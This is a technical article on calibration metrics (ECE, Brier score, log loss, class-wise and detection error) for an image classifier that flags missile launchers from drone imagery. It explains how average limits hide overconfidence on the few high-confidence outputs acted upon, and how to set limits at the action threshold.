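| Truck | 0.4 | (0.05 − 0.00)² = 0.0025 | (0.00 − 0.20)² = 0.04 |
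| Tank | 0.4 | (0.15 − 0.25)² = 0.01 | (0.25 − 0.20)² = 0.0025 |
| Weighted total | | Reliability: 0.0455 | Resolution: 0.035 |

The components reproduce the score: 0.0455 − 0.035 + 0.16 = 0.1705. This is worse than the 0.16 that someone would score by answering 0.2, the base rate, for every image. The classifier separates launchers from other vehicles to some extent, which lowers its score by 0.035, but its overconfidence raises the score by 0.0455. If the vendor could correct the three launcher probabilities to 0.50, 0.00 and 0.25, the score would fall to 0.125.

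This split is useful to a program office because poor reliability may be cheap to fix, whereas fixing poor resolution usually requires a better model or sensor. The split works here because several images share each probability. Lane notes that software usually gives every image a slightly different probability, so that each image forms its own group, resolution cancels uncertainty, and the whole score counts as reliability. The tester therefore has to group the outputs first, which again means choosing bins. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, give a version that avoids bins by fitting a curve of observed shares that never falls as the probability rises.

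### The constant answer and the base rate

Suppose a more realistic 20 of 1,000 images show a launcher, a base rate of 2 percent. A classifier that reports a launcher probability of 0.02 for every image is useless because it never finds a launcher. Yet its calibration error is zero, as with the vendor's constant 0.92, and its Brier score is 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1.

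By comparison, a working classifier might assign a launcher probability of 0.95 to 20 images, 16 of which show launchers, and 0.01 to the other 980, 4 of which show launchers.

| | Always 0.02 | Working classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found at 0.90 or above | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| False launcher reports | 0 | 4 |
| Launcher calibration error | 0 | 0.009 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0124 |
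| Uncertainty | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0077 |

Calibration error alone ranks the useless classifier above the other one. The Brier score ranks the two correctly because higher resolution improves the score, but a program office that required a "Brier score no more than 0.05" would accept both.

A stricter fixed limit on the Brier score would not solve the problem, because the score depends on the share of test images that show launchers. On a balanced set, where half the images show launchers, always answering with the base rate of 0.5 scores 0.25. The working classifier's mean squared error is 0.198 on launchers and 0.0038 on everything else. If those two figures stay the same and only the mix of images changes, its Brier score rises from 0.0077 at a 2 percent base rate to 0.10 on the balanced set. With a limit of 0.05, the classifier would pass at the 2 percent base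 rate but fail on the balanced set.

Prati and Johari show that this kind of change does not affect squared errors computed separately for the images that belong to a class and those that don't. The two figures, 0.198 and 0.0038, would therefore be better candidates for a limit that must still apply when the test set changes. They would still change if the new images of launchers were harder to classify than the old ones.

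Comparing Brier scores across data sets can mislead, as Hoessly shows with a medical example. In simulations based on US health survey data, a perfect model of who smokes had a median Brier score of 0.168, while a model of who has osteoporosis that overstated every risk by 0.1 scored 0.064. Lower scores are better, but the osteoporosis model scored lower because osteoporosis was rarer, at 7 percent against 26 percent for smoking.

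Even when two data sets have the same base rate, a flawed model can get a better (lower) Brier score on one than a perfect model gets on the other. In another pair of Hoessly's simulations, half of the cases in each data set were positive. A perfect model scored 0.200 where true risks clustered around one half, while a model with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179 where risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two image sets with equal numbers of launchers could differ in the same way if one had clear pictures and the other had hazy ones.

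One partial repair is to require a Brier score well below that of the constant answer on the same test set. The working classifier's score of 0.0077 is 61 percent below the constant answer's 0.0196. Hoessly cautions that a score close to the constant answer's doesn't prove that a model is bad, because the cases may be so uncertain that no model could do better. That distinction matters to a medical researcher, but a buyer may reasonably care less about it, because a classifier that adds almost nothing to the base rate isn't worth fielding, whatever the reason.

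### Log loss

Vendors often train classifiers by minimising log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, so they may offer it as evidence. For each image, the tester takes the probability that the classifier gave to the true class and computes minus its natural logarithm. The log loss is the average over images:

> Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the true class)

The log loss for the ten images is 0.85. Like the Brier score, log loss is strictly proper and mixes calibration with the ability to tell classes apart, and Sicking and colleagues call it a hybrid of the two. The score for always predicting the base rate also changes with that rate, from 0.098 at 2 percent to 0.693 on a balanced set.

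Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. One truck in the data set received a truck probability of only 0.03. If the classifier had given it 0.0001 and added the difference to its launcher probability, the three-class Brier score would have risen only from 0.455 to 0.466, but the log loss would have risen from 0.85 to 1.42. A probability of exactly zero for the true class makes the log loss infinite.

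A heavy penalty for near-certain predictions that turn out to be wrong has some merit, especially where software acts without review, but it applies equally when the mistake is in the answer key. If an analyst accidentally labels a launcher as a truck and the classifier correctly reports 0.9999 for launcher, the classifier still receives the full penalty. Lane warns that mislabelled test data could cause major problems for this metric. In an acceptance test, one disputed image could decide whether the vendor gets paid.

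The Brier score limits how much any single image can affect the result, which can work against the buyer. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a model can make incorrect predictions and still get a good Brier score if most of its other predictions are confident and accurate. For example, a model that correctly labels thousands of easy truck images can score well even if it gets a few launchers badly wrong.

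### Detectors that must also find the vehicles

All of these calculations assume that someone has already located the vehicles and supplied one per image. If the program buys an object detector, which searches a wide frame and draws a box around each vehicle, the tester has two more questions to answer.

The first is what counts as a correct detection. The usual rule divides the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area they cover, and accepts the detection if the result exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Suppose a detector gives ten boxes a confidence of 0.90, and nine pass at a threshold of 0.5 but only six at 0.75. Its calibration gap is zero at 0.5 and 0.30 at 0.75. *Beyond Classification* (2023) reports that two detectors tested on a standard set of photographs had similar calibration errors at 0.5, but one had a much lower error at 0.75.

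A vehicle that the detector misses has no box and no confidence, so the tester also has to decide how to treat it. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced detection ECE, which replaces the share of correct labels with precision, the share of detections that are correct. Detection ECE can also group detections by the position and size of the box, which helps because, as Lane reports, calibration tends to be worse near the edges of an image. But using five bins each for confidence, two position coordinates, width and height makes 3,125 bins, most of which will be empty in a test of ordinary size.

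Detection ECE does not count missed vehicles. Neither does a variant that accounts for how well the boxes fit, according to *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023). If a detector finds nine of the 100 launchers in a test and raises one false alarm, all at a confidence of 0.90, its detection ECE is zero. Lane describes alternatives that count misses. One, modelled on the Brier score, treats each missed object as a detection with a confidence of zero, which adds the maximum penalty of 1. The detector in this example would average 0.91 on that measure, where the best possible score is zero.

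Many detectors produce large numbers of boxes with confidences near zero. Nearly all of these boxes are wrong, so their low confidences are well calibrated. These boxes dominate the weighted average, and a vendor can lower its calibration error by letting the software output more of them. A requirement for a detector should therefore set a minimum confidence below which detections don't count.

### What a limit on each metric can carry

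| Metric | What a limit can secure | What it leaves open | What the contract must define |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Confidence close to accuracy on average, over all labels | Errors on one class; overconfidence as against underconfidence | Number and edges of bins; absolute or squared gaps |
| Class-wise error | Launcher probabilities that are right on average, over all images | The few high launcher probabilities on which people act | As for ECE, plus a separate limit for each important class |
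| Maximum error | No large gap in any bin with enough data | Rare outputs | Minimum number of images per bin |
| Brier score | Good probabilities overall, including some ability to separate classes | Whether a bad score comes from poor calibration | Which classes to score; any division by their number; the base rate |
| Log loss | Few near-certain mistakes | As for the Brier score | Treatment of zero probabilities and disputed labels |

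Expected calibration error, class-wise error and maximum error can all be zero for a classifier that never declares a launcher. A calibration limit therefore needs to be paired with a minimum for how much the classifier finds or how well it separates the classes.

A minimum recall at the action threshold is easier to set and to explain to a commander than a minimum resolution, although resolution is the natural choice in theory. The highest possible resolution equals the uncertainty of the test set, which is 0.0196 at a 2 percent base rate and 0.25 on a balanced set, so the minimum would have to change with every test set. A recall requirement would state that at least a given share of the launchers in the test images must receive the label "missile launcher" with a confidence of 0.90 or above. The classifier that always answers 0.02 has a recall of zero, and the working classifier has a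 recall of 80 percent.

The floor would be just as easy to exploit without the calibration limit. A vendor could find all the launchers by reporting a launcher probability of 0.99 for every image, but it would also make 980 false reports in a test of 1,000 images. Its launcher calibration error would be 0.97.

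## How a classifier meets an average limit and fails on the decisions that matter

Suppose the test of the vehicle classifier on 10,000 images gives these results, where "routine" covers every label except "missile launcher".

| Labels | Number | Mean confidence | Share correct | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,800 | 0.95 | 96% | −0.01 |
| Missile launcher | 200 | 0.95 | 55% | +0.40 |
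| All | 10,000 | 0.95 | 95.18% | −0.0018 |

For simplicity, assume every confidence is exactly 0.95, so all the labels fall in one bin. The classifier is right on 9,408 routine labels and 110 launcher labels, or 9,518 in total. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.0018, well below a 0.05 limit, yet 45 percent of its launcher labels are wrong.

All 200 launcher labels have confidence scores above the action threshold of 0.90, so the system forwards them without analyst review. A unit that took those scores literally would expect about 10 false reports but would get 90.

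The launcher labels make up 2 percent of the outputs, so their gap of 0.40 adds only 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 to the average gap. The routine labels are slightly underconfident and add 0.98 × (−0.01) = −0.0098, which brings the average gap to −0.0018.

Narrower bins would not reveal the problem, because routine labels and launcher labels have the same confidence. Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is also 0.0018. If the other 9,800 images contain hardly any launchers, a minimum recall would not reveal the problem either, because the classifier has found nearly every launcher. Precision on launcher labels would reveal it, since it is only 55 percent. A test team would probably have that figure, but the classifier would still meet its calibration requirement.

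The classifier can pass even when no errors cancel. If the routine confidence is 0.97 and everything else stays the same, both groups are overconfident and the ECE is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0178, still only a little over a third of the limit. The routine labels account for over half of that figure, although a gap of 0.01 on trucks and tanks hardly matters. A vendor paid for lowering the ECE would therefore gain most by improving confidence on the routine labels.

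### How large a gap an average limit allows

Suppose a group holds a share p of all outputs and has a calibration gap of g. If the tester scores the group separately, it adds p × |g| to the average. No other group can add less than zero, so when the average is at most e:

> p × |g| ≤ e, and therefore |g| ≤ e ÷ p

If the group shares its bins with other outputs, as the launcher labels do, errors can cancel and the gap can be larger still. This is what a limit of 0.05 allows without any cancelling:

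| Group's share of outputs | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 2.50 |

A calibration gap can't exceed 1, so the limit allows any gap in a group that makes up 5 percent or less of the outputs. If every launcher label were wrong and routine confidence were back at 0.95, the classifier would still be right on 9,408 of 10,000 labels, and its ECE would be 0.0092.

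Rossellini and colleagues prove a version of this rule for ranges of confidence, in which the average gap within any range is at most the ECE divided by the share of outputs in that range. They also propose a measure called cutoff calibration error, which multiplies the gap in each range by the range's share of outputs and takes the largest result. The ranges include everything above an action threshold, which is the range that matters for a forwarding rule. But because of the multiplication, the result for launcher probabilities of 0.90 and above is again 0.008.

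Multicalibration, a stricter standard, has the same weakness. It requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, which might include launcher labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the error as the largest group ECE after each group's ECE is weighted by the group's size. A contract that limited multicalibration error to 0.05 would therefore also accept the miscalibrated launcher labels.

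Tightening the limit doesn't work either. To hold the launcher gap to 0.05, the program office would have to set the average limit at 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. In a test of 10,000 labels at a confidence of 0.95, chance typically moves the share of correct labels up or down by about 0.002, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would fail it about two times in three.

### Why class-wise error does not cure this

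Class-wise error compares the launcher probabilities the classifier assigns to all images with the share of images that show launchers. *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training better-calibrated classifiers, presents it as a more comprehensive measure than ECE, because common classes can overshadow rare ones in ECE.

Class-wise error helps less than one might hope. It gives each class equal weight in the final average, but the launcher class's own score still counts every image equally, and 98 percent of the images are easy cases of "not a launcher". The classifier gives nearly all of the 9,800 routine images a launcher probability close to zero, and hardly any of them show launchers, so they add almost nothing to the error. The 200 launcher labels add 0.008, as before, so the launcher class scores about 0.008. If all 200 labels were wrong, the class would score 0.019 and still pass.

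Averaging over the ten classes then dilutes the error again. If the other nine classes scored 0.002 each, the average would be 0.0026.

The dilution gets worse as the number of classes grows. Ullah, Schultheis and colleagues (2024), in *Labels in Extremes*, tested software that tags documents from a set of 3,956 possible tags. Nearly all tags are irrelevant to any one document and get a probability near zero. Over all tags, one classifier had a calibration error of 0.05, which looked almost perfect. On the five highest-scoring tags for each document, the ones the software would output, the error was 9.25. This was easy to fix once the researchers had measured it, and recalibrating those top tags cut the error to 0.59.

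They also show that a classifier can have a class-wise error of zero and still be overconfident in the labels it assigns. Suppose the software gives a tag a probability of 0.7 on two equally common kinds of document, and the tag is correct for 80 percent of the first kind and 60 percent of the second. The tag is calibrated because it is correct 70 percent of the time overall. But on the first kind, a different tag scores 0.9, so the software assigns that one instead. It assigns the 0.7 tag only to the second kind, where the tag is correct 60 percent of the time. This particular problem can't affect the launcher labels at 0.90 and above, because the vehicle classifier's ten probabilities add up to 1, so it always assigns a class with a probability above 0.5.

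### Common and rare classes

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which tested models that read pulse signals, notes that no average calibration measure can detect variation between subsets of the data. Mixing common classes with rare ones is the most obvious way to lose this variation, and it hides the classifier's calibration on the launcher labels.

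The effect appears even when no class is rare. In Gupta and Ramdas's photograph test, the ten classes were equally common. Among outputs with a confidence of 0.9 or above, the overall gap was about 0.01. When the classifier predicted one class, which it did for roughly 8 percent of the test images, the gap was about 0.05. That class added only about 0.004 to the average.

Evidence from unbalanced data is more mixed. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) reports the ECE of several models separately for each class of bird. For two of them, many classes had an ECE below 0.04 while others were above 0.06, and both models were overconfident on the rare classes. Two better-calibrated models stayed underconfident on the rare classes, so rarity doesn't always bring overconfidence. Some of the badly calibrated classes may also have occurred only in very noisy recordings,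 so the noise could explain their poor calibration. The same doubt would arise with launchers if most launcher images in a test showed camouflaged vehicles.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict 25 medical conditions in intensive-care patients. Their main model had an average ECE of 2.08 percent, but its error for the "positive class" was 49.2 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to severe overconfidence about the rarer conditions, but their calculation appears to group patients by whether they really had the condition, and even a perfectly calibrated model does badly on that measure.

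Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 images a launcher probability of 0.60, and 60 of them show launchers. The probability is exactly right. But if the tester looks only at the 60 launcher images, the share showing launchers is 100 percent, which differs from the stated probability by 0.40. Among the other 40 images the share is zero, and the gap is 0.60. Neither gap reveals a fault in the classifier. A contract that asks for calibration error "for each class" should therefore require the tester to group outputs by the label the classifier gave, because a tester who grouped them by the true class could fail a good product.

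### Low and high confidence

An average also depends most on the confidence levels that hold the most outputs. Suppose the drones fly higher, so the images are less clear. The classifier now gives 9,500 labels at a confidence of 0.60, of which 60 percent are correct, and 500 labels at 0.95, of which 75 percent are correct. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. The system forwards the 500 confident labels, and 125 of them are wrong, but the unit would expect only 25 errors. Here the two groups fall in different bins, so maximum calibration error would show the gap of 0.20.

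This pattern of error is realistic. Ullah and colleagues found that the deep networks they tested tended to overstate high probabilities and understate low ones, particularly on larger data sets.

The imbalance can also run the other way. *XClass* (2026) describes a classifier for X-ray sources in other galaxies, such as black holes and neutron stars with companion stars. It gave 98.2 percent of sources a confidence of at least 0.9 and had an ECE of 0.002. Yet for the 40 sources in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, accuracy exceeded confidence by 0.17. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.07 in a bin that size, but 0.17 would be unusual. *XClass* describes this underconfidence as safe for astronomers who want to choose their own cutoffs. In the vehicle system, labels in that bin would go to an analyst, and underconfidence would take up some of the analyst's time. The ECE would have been the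 same if the classifier had been overconfident by the same amount.

### Easy and hard conditions

The clearest experiment on difficulty comes from medicine. *SCALE* (Liu and Hassanpour, 2026) tested eight image models on 977 pictures of bowel polyps. Seven pathologists had each sorted every picture into one of two types, and the study used their agreement as a measure of difficulty. The panel split four to three on 164 of the pictures.

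All eight models had an overall ECE between 0.022 and 0.045, so all would pass a limit of 0.05. On the 164 hardest pictures, their ECEs ranged from 0.111 to 0.310. The overall figure predicts little about the hard cases, as three of the models show.

| Model | Overall ECE | ECE on pictures with at least six of seven agreeing | ECE on four-to-three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.150 |
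| PLIP | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.310 |
| GigaPath | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.111 |

A hospital that chose between PLIP and GigaPath on overall ECE would pick PLIP, even though its error on the hardest pictures was almost three times GigaPath's. PLIP's error on those pictures was 0.310. Weighted by their share of the test set, that comes to 0.052, which is more than PLIP's overall ECE of 0.033. This is possible only if errors on the hard pictures offset opposite errors on the easier ones.

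Some of the difference is probably an artefact. Liu and Hassanpour used 15 bins, so 164 pictures spread evenly would leave about 11 in each. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of roughly 0.09 by chance, so GigaPath's 0.111 may be mostly noise, but PLIP's 0.310 can't be. The labels are also least reliable on these pictures, because one pathologist's change of mind would reverse the "correct" answer. Even so, the calibration error rose with difficulty for every model, including on the intermediate group, where five of the seven pathologists agreed.

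Temperature scaling, the simple correction a vendor would probably try first, helped little on the hard cases. It reduced the eight models' average error on the four-to-three splits from 0.191 to 0.175.

Conditions such as haze, distance and camouflage make drone imagery harder to classify. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared several methods of classifying the ground in overhead optical and radar images, and plotted calibration separately for cloudy and cloud-free areas. Several methods were consistently overconfident in the cloudy areas. A vendor can meet an average limit with such a classifier if the test set is mostly clear-weather images.

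### Overconfidence and underconfidence

ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, and the two cancel when they fall in the same bin. *Beyond ECE* (2026) argues that the measure therefore misses the information that matters most in high-stakes uses, where detecting overconfidence is a safety requirement.

Cancelling can hide errors in large groups as well as rare ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for cancelling errors in 12 large language models. They tested each model on four collections of questions and choices, including medical exam questions, which gave 48 combinations. For each combination, they trained a second model to place inputs with similar calibration errors near each other, and used it to sort fresh test cases into overconfident and underconfident groups. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration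 error in the worse group was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. On average, that group held 41 percent of the test cases.

Under the e-over-p rule, a limit of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.12 in a group of that size, and more if errors cancel. The other 30 combinations showed smaller differences, so hidden groups are common in this evidence but far from universal. The researchers always reported the worse of two groups, so chance would inflate the difference a little. To check that the groups were real, they repeated the analysis with shuffled labels and different random starting points.

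The finding also suggests that reporting each known group separately may not be enough. One collection was already divided into "helpful" and "harmless" examples, but that division did not capture the overconfident and underconfident groups. A program office can name launcher labels in advance because it knows what the unit will act on, but it may not know that the classifier is overconfident about, say, vehicles parked beside buildings. A search like this one could help testers find such groups, though it would need far more launcher images than most programs will have.

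When a classifier's confidence errs in one direction overall and in the other for an important group, correcting the average can make that group's errors worse. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) studied graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. On two data sets, the networks were underconfident overall but overconfident about items with many links, at least at high confidence. Existing correction methods raised the networks' confidence, which reduced the overall expected calibration error (ECE) but increased the overconfidence about highly linked items.

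The vehicle classifier is in the same position. It is underconfident by 0.0018 overall, so a vendor could bring its ECE to zero by raising every confidence by 0.0018. The launcher gap would then rise from 0.40 to 0.4018. That increase is tiny, but it would be larger if the routine labels were more underconfident, and the vendor could report the lower ECE as an improvement.

Reporting the gap between confidence and accuracy with its sign, separately for each type of output, reveals failures that an average can hide. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does this for a model that makes four types of decisions. The model was overconfident on one type and underconfident on another. On the other two, its calibration errors were no larger than a perfectly calibrated model might produce by chance with so few examples. The tester set this threshold for each type by simulating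 a perfectly calibrated model 300 times and taking the error exceeded in only 5 percent of the runs. A program office could ask for the same check to avoid blaming a vendor for noise in a small group.

### Where the average is useful

The average has advantages. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, explains that weighting bins by their size makes ECE much more stable and less prone to outliers than an unweighted sum. In the vehicle test, chance moves the share of correct labels by about 0.002 across all 10,000 labels, but by about 0.035 across the 200 launcher labels. An overall shift of 0.01, perhaps after the vendor compresses the model, would therefore be detectable in the full set but not among the launcher labels alone.

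ECE is also easy to compare, since researchers commonly report it, and it takes very little computation. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, reviews its defects at length but concedes that it may remain in use because it is easy, intuitive and good enough for most applications.

There is also a mathematical case for it. Rossellini and colleagues consider someone who acts whenever a probability reaches some threshold. They show that taking the probabilities at face value adds, on average, no more than the ECE to the loss that person would have if they made the best possible use of the same outputs.

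The launcher labels satisfy this guarantee. For a calibrated classifier, an action threshold of 0.90 is right if a false report costs nine times as much as a missed launcher, so this example assigns a cost of 0.90 to each false report and 0.10 to each missed launcher. Forwarding the 200 labels produces 90 false reports, at a cost of 81. Withholding them all would miss 110 launchers, at a cost of 11. The avoidable loss is 70, or 0.007 per image over 10,000 images, which is just below the launcher class's calibration error of 0.008.

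Whether an average loss of 0.007 is small depends on who bears it. If the software only counted vehicles on a road, an error on one label would matter about as much as an error on any other, and a low average loss would meet the buyer's needs. The unit that receives launcher reports bears the entire loss, which is 0.35 on each of 200 reports.

An average limit also protects large groups well. If 92 percent of a classifier's labels are at or above the action threshold, an ECE of 0.05 limits the overall gap for those labels to at most 0.054. A program that acts on most of its outputs and treats them all alike could reasonably rely on an average limit.

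A high ECE is more informative than a low one for choosing among vendors. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so a classifier with an ECE of 0.20 must have a gap of at least 0.20 in some bin. If the test is large enough to rule out chance, a program office can drop that product from a shortlist, or send it back for recalibration, without further analysis.

Ranking the remaining products by ECE is riskier. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators that flag harmful text. Their ECEs ranged from 0.127 to 0.368, and the differences were too large to be explained by chance or binning. A buyer who chose the ranked model with the lowest ECE would have bought the one that missed the largest share of harmful items.

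## Setting the limit at the action threshold

The unit in the vehicle example acts on 200 of the classifier's 10,000 outputs, so the calibration limit should apply to those 200. A program office can identify the right outputs by looking at what the system does with each one.

1. List the actions that an output triggers. The vehicle system forwards some labels to units, puts others in an analyst's queue and drops the rest.
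2. Record the confidence at which each action begins, and for which labels. Forwarding begins at 0.90.
3. Define the group of outputs that trigger the action of concern. Here these are the declarations, meaning the images that the classifier labels "missile launcher" with a confidence of 0.90 or above.
4. Limit the calibration gap within that group.

If the office settles on a limit of 0.05, the condition is:

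> mean confidence of the declarations − share of the declarations that are correct ≤ 0.05

The classifier that passed a limit on average error with 0.0018 now scores 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and fails. The calculation needs no bins, and correct labels on trucks can't lower the result.

A false truck report probably does less harm than a false launcher report, so one threshold for all ten classes may be wrong for most of them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) describes setting a separate threshold for each label when some errors do more harm than others, which leaves fewer test items per threshold. Brom and Weigang studied two models, Jev and Laya, that choose among options supplied in text, and found that vendors use the word "confidence" for different quantities. Laya returns the largest probability and a second figure based on how spread out all the probabilities are. Jev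 rescales the largest probability so that an even split between the options scores zero. With ten classes, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.889 on Jev's scale. No threshold on Laya's second figure is equivalent to 0.90, because that figure can rank two images in the opposite order from the largest probability. Jev also rounds to two decimals, so a drafter should say whether 0.896 counts as 0.90.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

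Suppose a false launcher report costs F, a missed launcher costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability that a label is correct is p, forwarding it costs (1 − p) × F on average and withholding it costs p × M. Forwarding is the cheaper choice when:

> p ≥ F ÷ (F + M)

A threshold of 0.90 is therefore right if a false report is nine times as bad as a missed launcher. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version of this rule and shows that multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the decisions unchanged, so the program office only has to say how many missed launchers are as bad as one false report, without putting a dollar value on a missed launcher.

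Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known loan dataset listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. The equivalent mistake here would be to count a missed launcher as a loss of 1 and a reported one as a gain of 1, which counts the same benefit twice. That doubles M and lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82.

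In the vehicle system, a launcher label below 0.90 goes to an analyst, who will probably confirm it a little later. Not forwarding the label then mainly takes up the analyst's time, whether or not the label is right. For this case, Brom and Weigang derive a threshold of 1 − R ÷ F, where R is the loss from a review and F is the loss from a false report. If a false report is ten times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.90. If each real launcher also suffers a delay, with a loss of D, and the analyst makes no mistakes, the threshold becomes (F − R) ÷ (F + D). With R = 1, D = 10 and F = 100, that is 99 ÷ 110, which is again 0.90.

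Commanders may be unwilling to name such figures. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008), a paper on automatic target recognition (ATR), states that the costs of confusing hostile and friendly targets are difficult to quantify. Its method instead sets thresholds from constraints the decision-maker will accept, and the paper tests it on radar data for ten ground targets. An office that uses this method can still calculate the implied cost ratio and ask the commander whether it seems right.

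Leaving the threshold to the vendor is risky because the vendor might choose the one that maximises F1, a common score that combines precision and recall. When Brom and Weigang did this for Jev on 1,000 requests in Portuguese, the system accepted 97.2 percent of the answers without review, including 39 wrong ones, and sent only 14 correct answers to a person. F1 gives wrongly accepted answers and unnecessary reviews almost equal weight, so maximising it gives a poor threshold wherever a wrong action is much worse than a review.

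### What an overconfidence of 0.05 does at 0.90

If the classifier is overconfident by 0.05, 15 of every 100 labels at 0.90 are false instead of 10. When a false report is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, forwarding one of these labels has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, compared with 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for withholding it. The unit's 0.90 threshold would be right only if a false report were about 5.7 times as bad as a missed launcher.

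The same gap matters more, in relative terms, at higher confidence:

| Mean confidence of 200 declarations | False reports the confidence implies | False reports with overconfidence of 0.05 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| 0.99 | 2 | 12 | 6 times |

Overconfidence leads to the wrong decision only near the threshold. Labels scored at 0.92 are correct only 87% of the time and should have gone to an analyst. Forwarding labels scored at 0.98 is still the right decision, because they are correct 93% of the time, but the unit will get more false reports than it planned for.

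The office can choose the limit based on how many false reports the unit can handle. If declarations average 0.95 confidence and the unit can handle 20 false reports among 200, the limit is 0.05. If it can handle only 14, the limit is 0.02. Every declaration has a confidence of at least 0.90, so whatever the average is, a system that meets a limit of 0.05 must be correct in at least 85 percent of its declarations in the test.

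The office could instead require that 90 percent of forwarded launcher labels be correct. This is simpler than a calibration limit, and it is enough if the threshold will never move and nobody will read the confidence. It also closes a loophole in the calibration limit. Suppose 200 declarations at 0.95 are right 86 percent of the time, a gap of 0.09. The vendor could cap all confidences at 0.90, which cuts the gap to 0.04 and passes the calibration test, but the unit would still get 28 false reports. The calibration limit is worth adding when units plan around the confidence or adjust the threshold. The same test data will support both requirements.

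Brom and Weigang measured how poor calibration affects a system of this kind. They measured loss in human reviews, counted a wrong automatic action as ten reviews, and set the threshold at 0.90. Sending everything to a person would give a loss of 1 per item. One version of Laya had a loss of 0.99 per item as delivered, barely better than reviewing everything. Temperature scaling reduced the loss to 0.79. When a wrong action counted as 100 reviews, which puts the threshold at 0.99, the same model's loss was 3.04 as delivered and 1.28 after temperature scaling, both worse than reviewing everything.

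For another version of Laya, temperature scaling seemed to raise the cost at 0.99, from 0.83 to 1.01. The difference comes from five accepted errors against one, so it may be chance. Even so, a single constant fitted to all outputs may not correct the few most confident ones, so the office should measure the gap among declarations after the vendor makes its corrections.

### When underconfidence matters

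The condition above limits only overconfidence. If launcher labels with 0.92 confidence are right 99 percent of the time, the system still forwards them and the unit gets fewer false reports than it expected, so there is little reason to reject the product.

Underconfidence does harm when it keeps labels below the threshold. If the classifier reports a launcher at 0.80, the image waits in the queue, even if such labels are right 95 percent of the time. A two-sided limit on declarations would not detect this problem, because the image was never declared. The office has to either limit underconfidence below the threshold, say among launcher labels from 0.70 to 0.90, or require the system to declare a minimum share of the launchers. A two-sided limit on declarations makes sense if other software uses the confidence number, for example to combine the drone's report with a radar track.

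A signed average can hide errors that cancel within the group. Suppose 150 declarations have a confidence of 0.99 and are all correct, while 50 have a confidence of 0.91 and only 38 are correct. The mean confidence is 0.97 and the share correct is 0.94, so the gap is 0.03 and the product passes. But only 76 percent of the 50 declarations closest to the threshold are correct, and the system should not be forwarding them.

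*V-ECE* (2026) splits calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that sum to the total. In this example, the overconfident part is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 and the underconfident part is 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075. The signed gap is the difference between them, so the two parts partly cancel. Limiting only the overconfident part would prevent this, but the tester would have to estimate the share of correct outputs at each confidence level, which brings back the difficulties of ECE. Checking a narrow band just above the threshold is easier.

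### Measures that are testable and actionable

Rossellini and colleagues say a calibration measure should be testable, meaning that a tester can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable, meaning that a small value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but not testable in general. A program office could make it testable by requiring the classifier to report only a limited set of values, such as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99.

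An alternative, distance from calibration, has the opposite problem. It measures how far the probabilities would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example, 750 of 1,000 images show launchers, and the classifier reports 0.74 for every launcher and 0.76 for everything else. Changing every probability to 0.75 would make the classifier perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. But a unit that acts on probabilities of 0.75 or higher would act on every false target and ignore every launcher.

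They propose their own measure, Cutoff Calibration Error, which multiplies the gap in each range of probabilities by that range's share of the outputs and takes the largest result. The measure applies to yes-or-no questions, so a ten-class classifier needs a separate calculation for launchers against everything else. Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026) explain in *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* that binning all the probabilities together requires a number of bins that grows exponentially with the number of classes.

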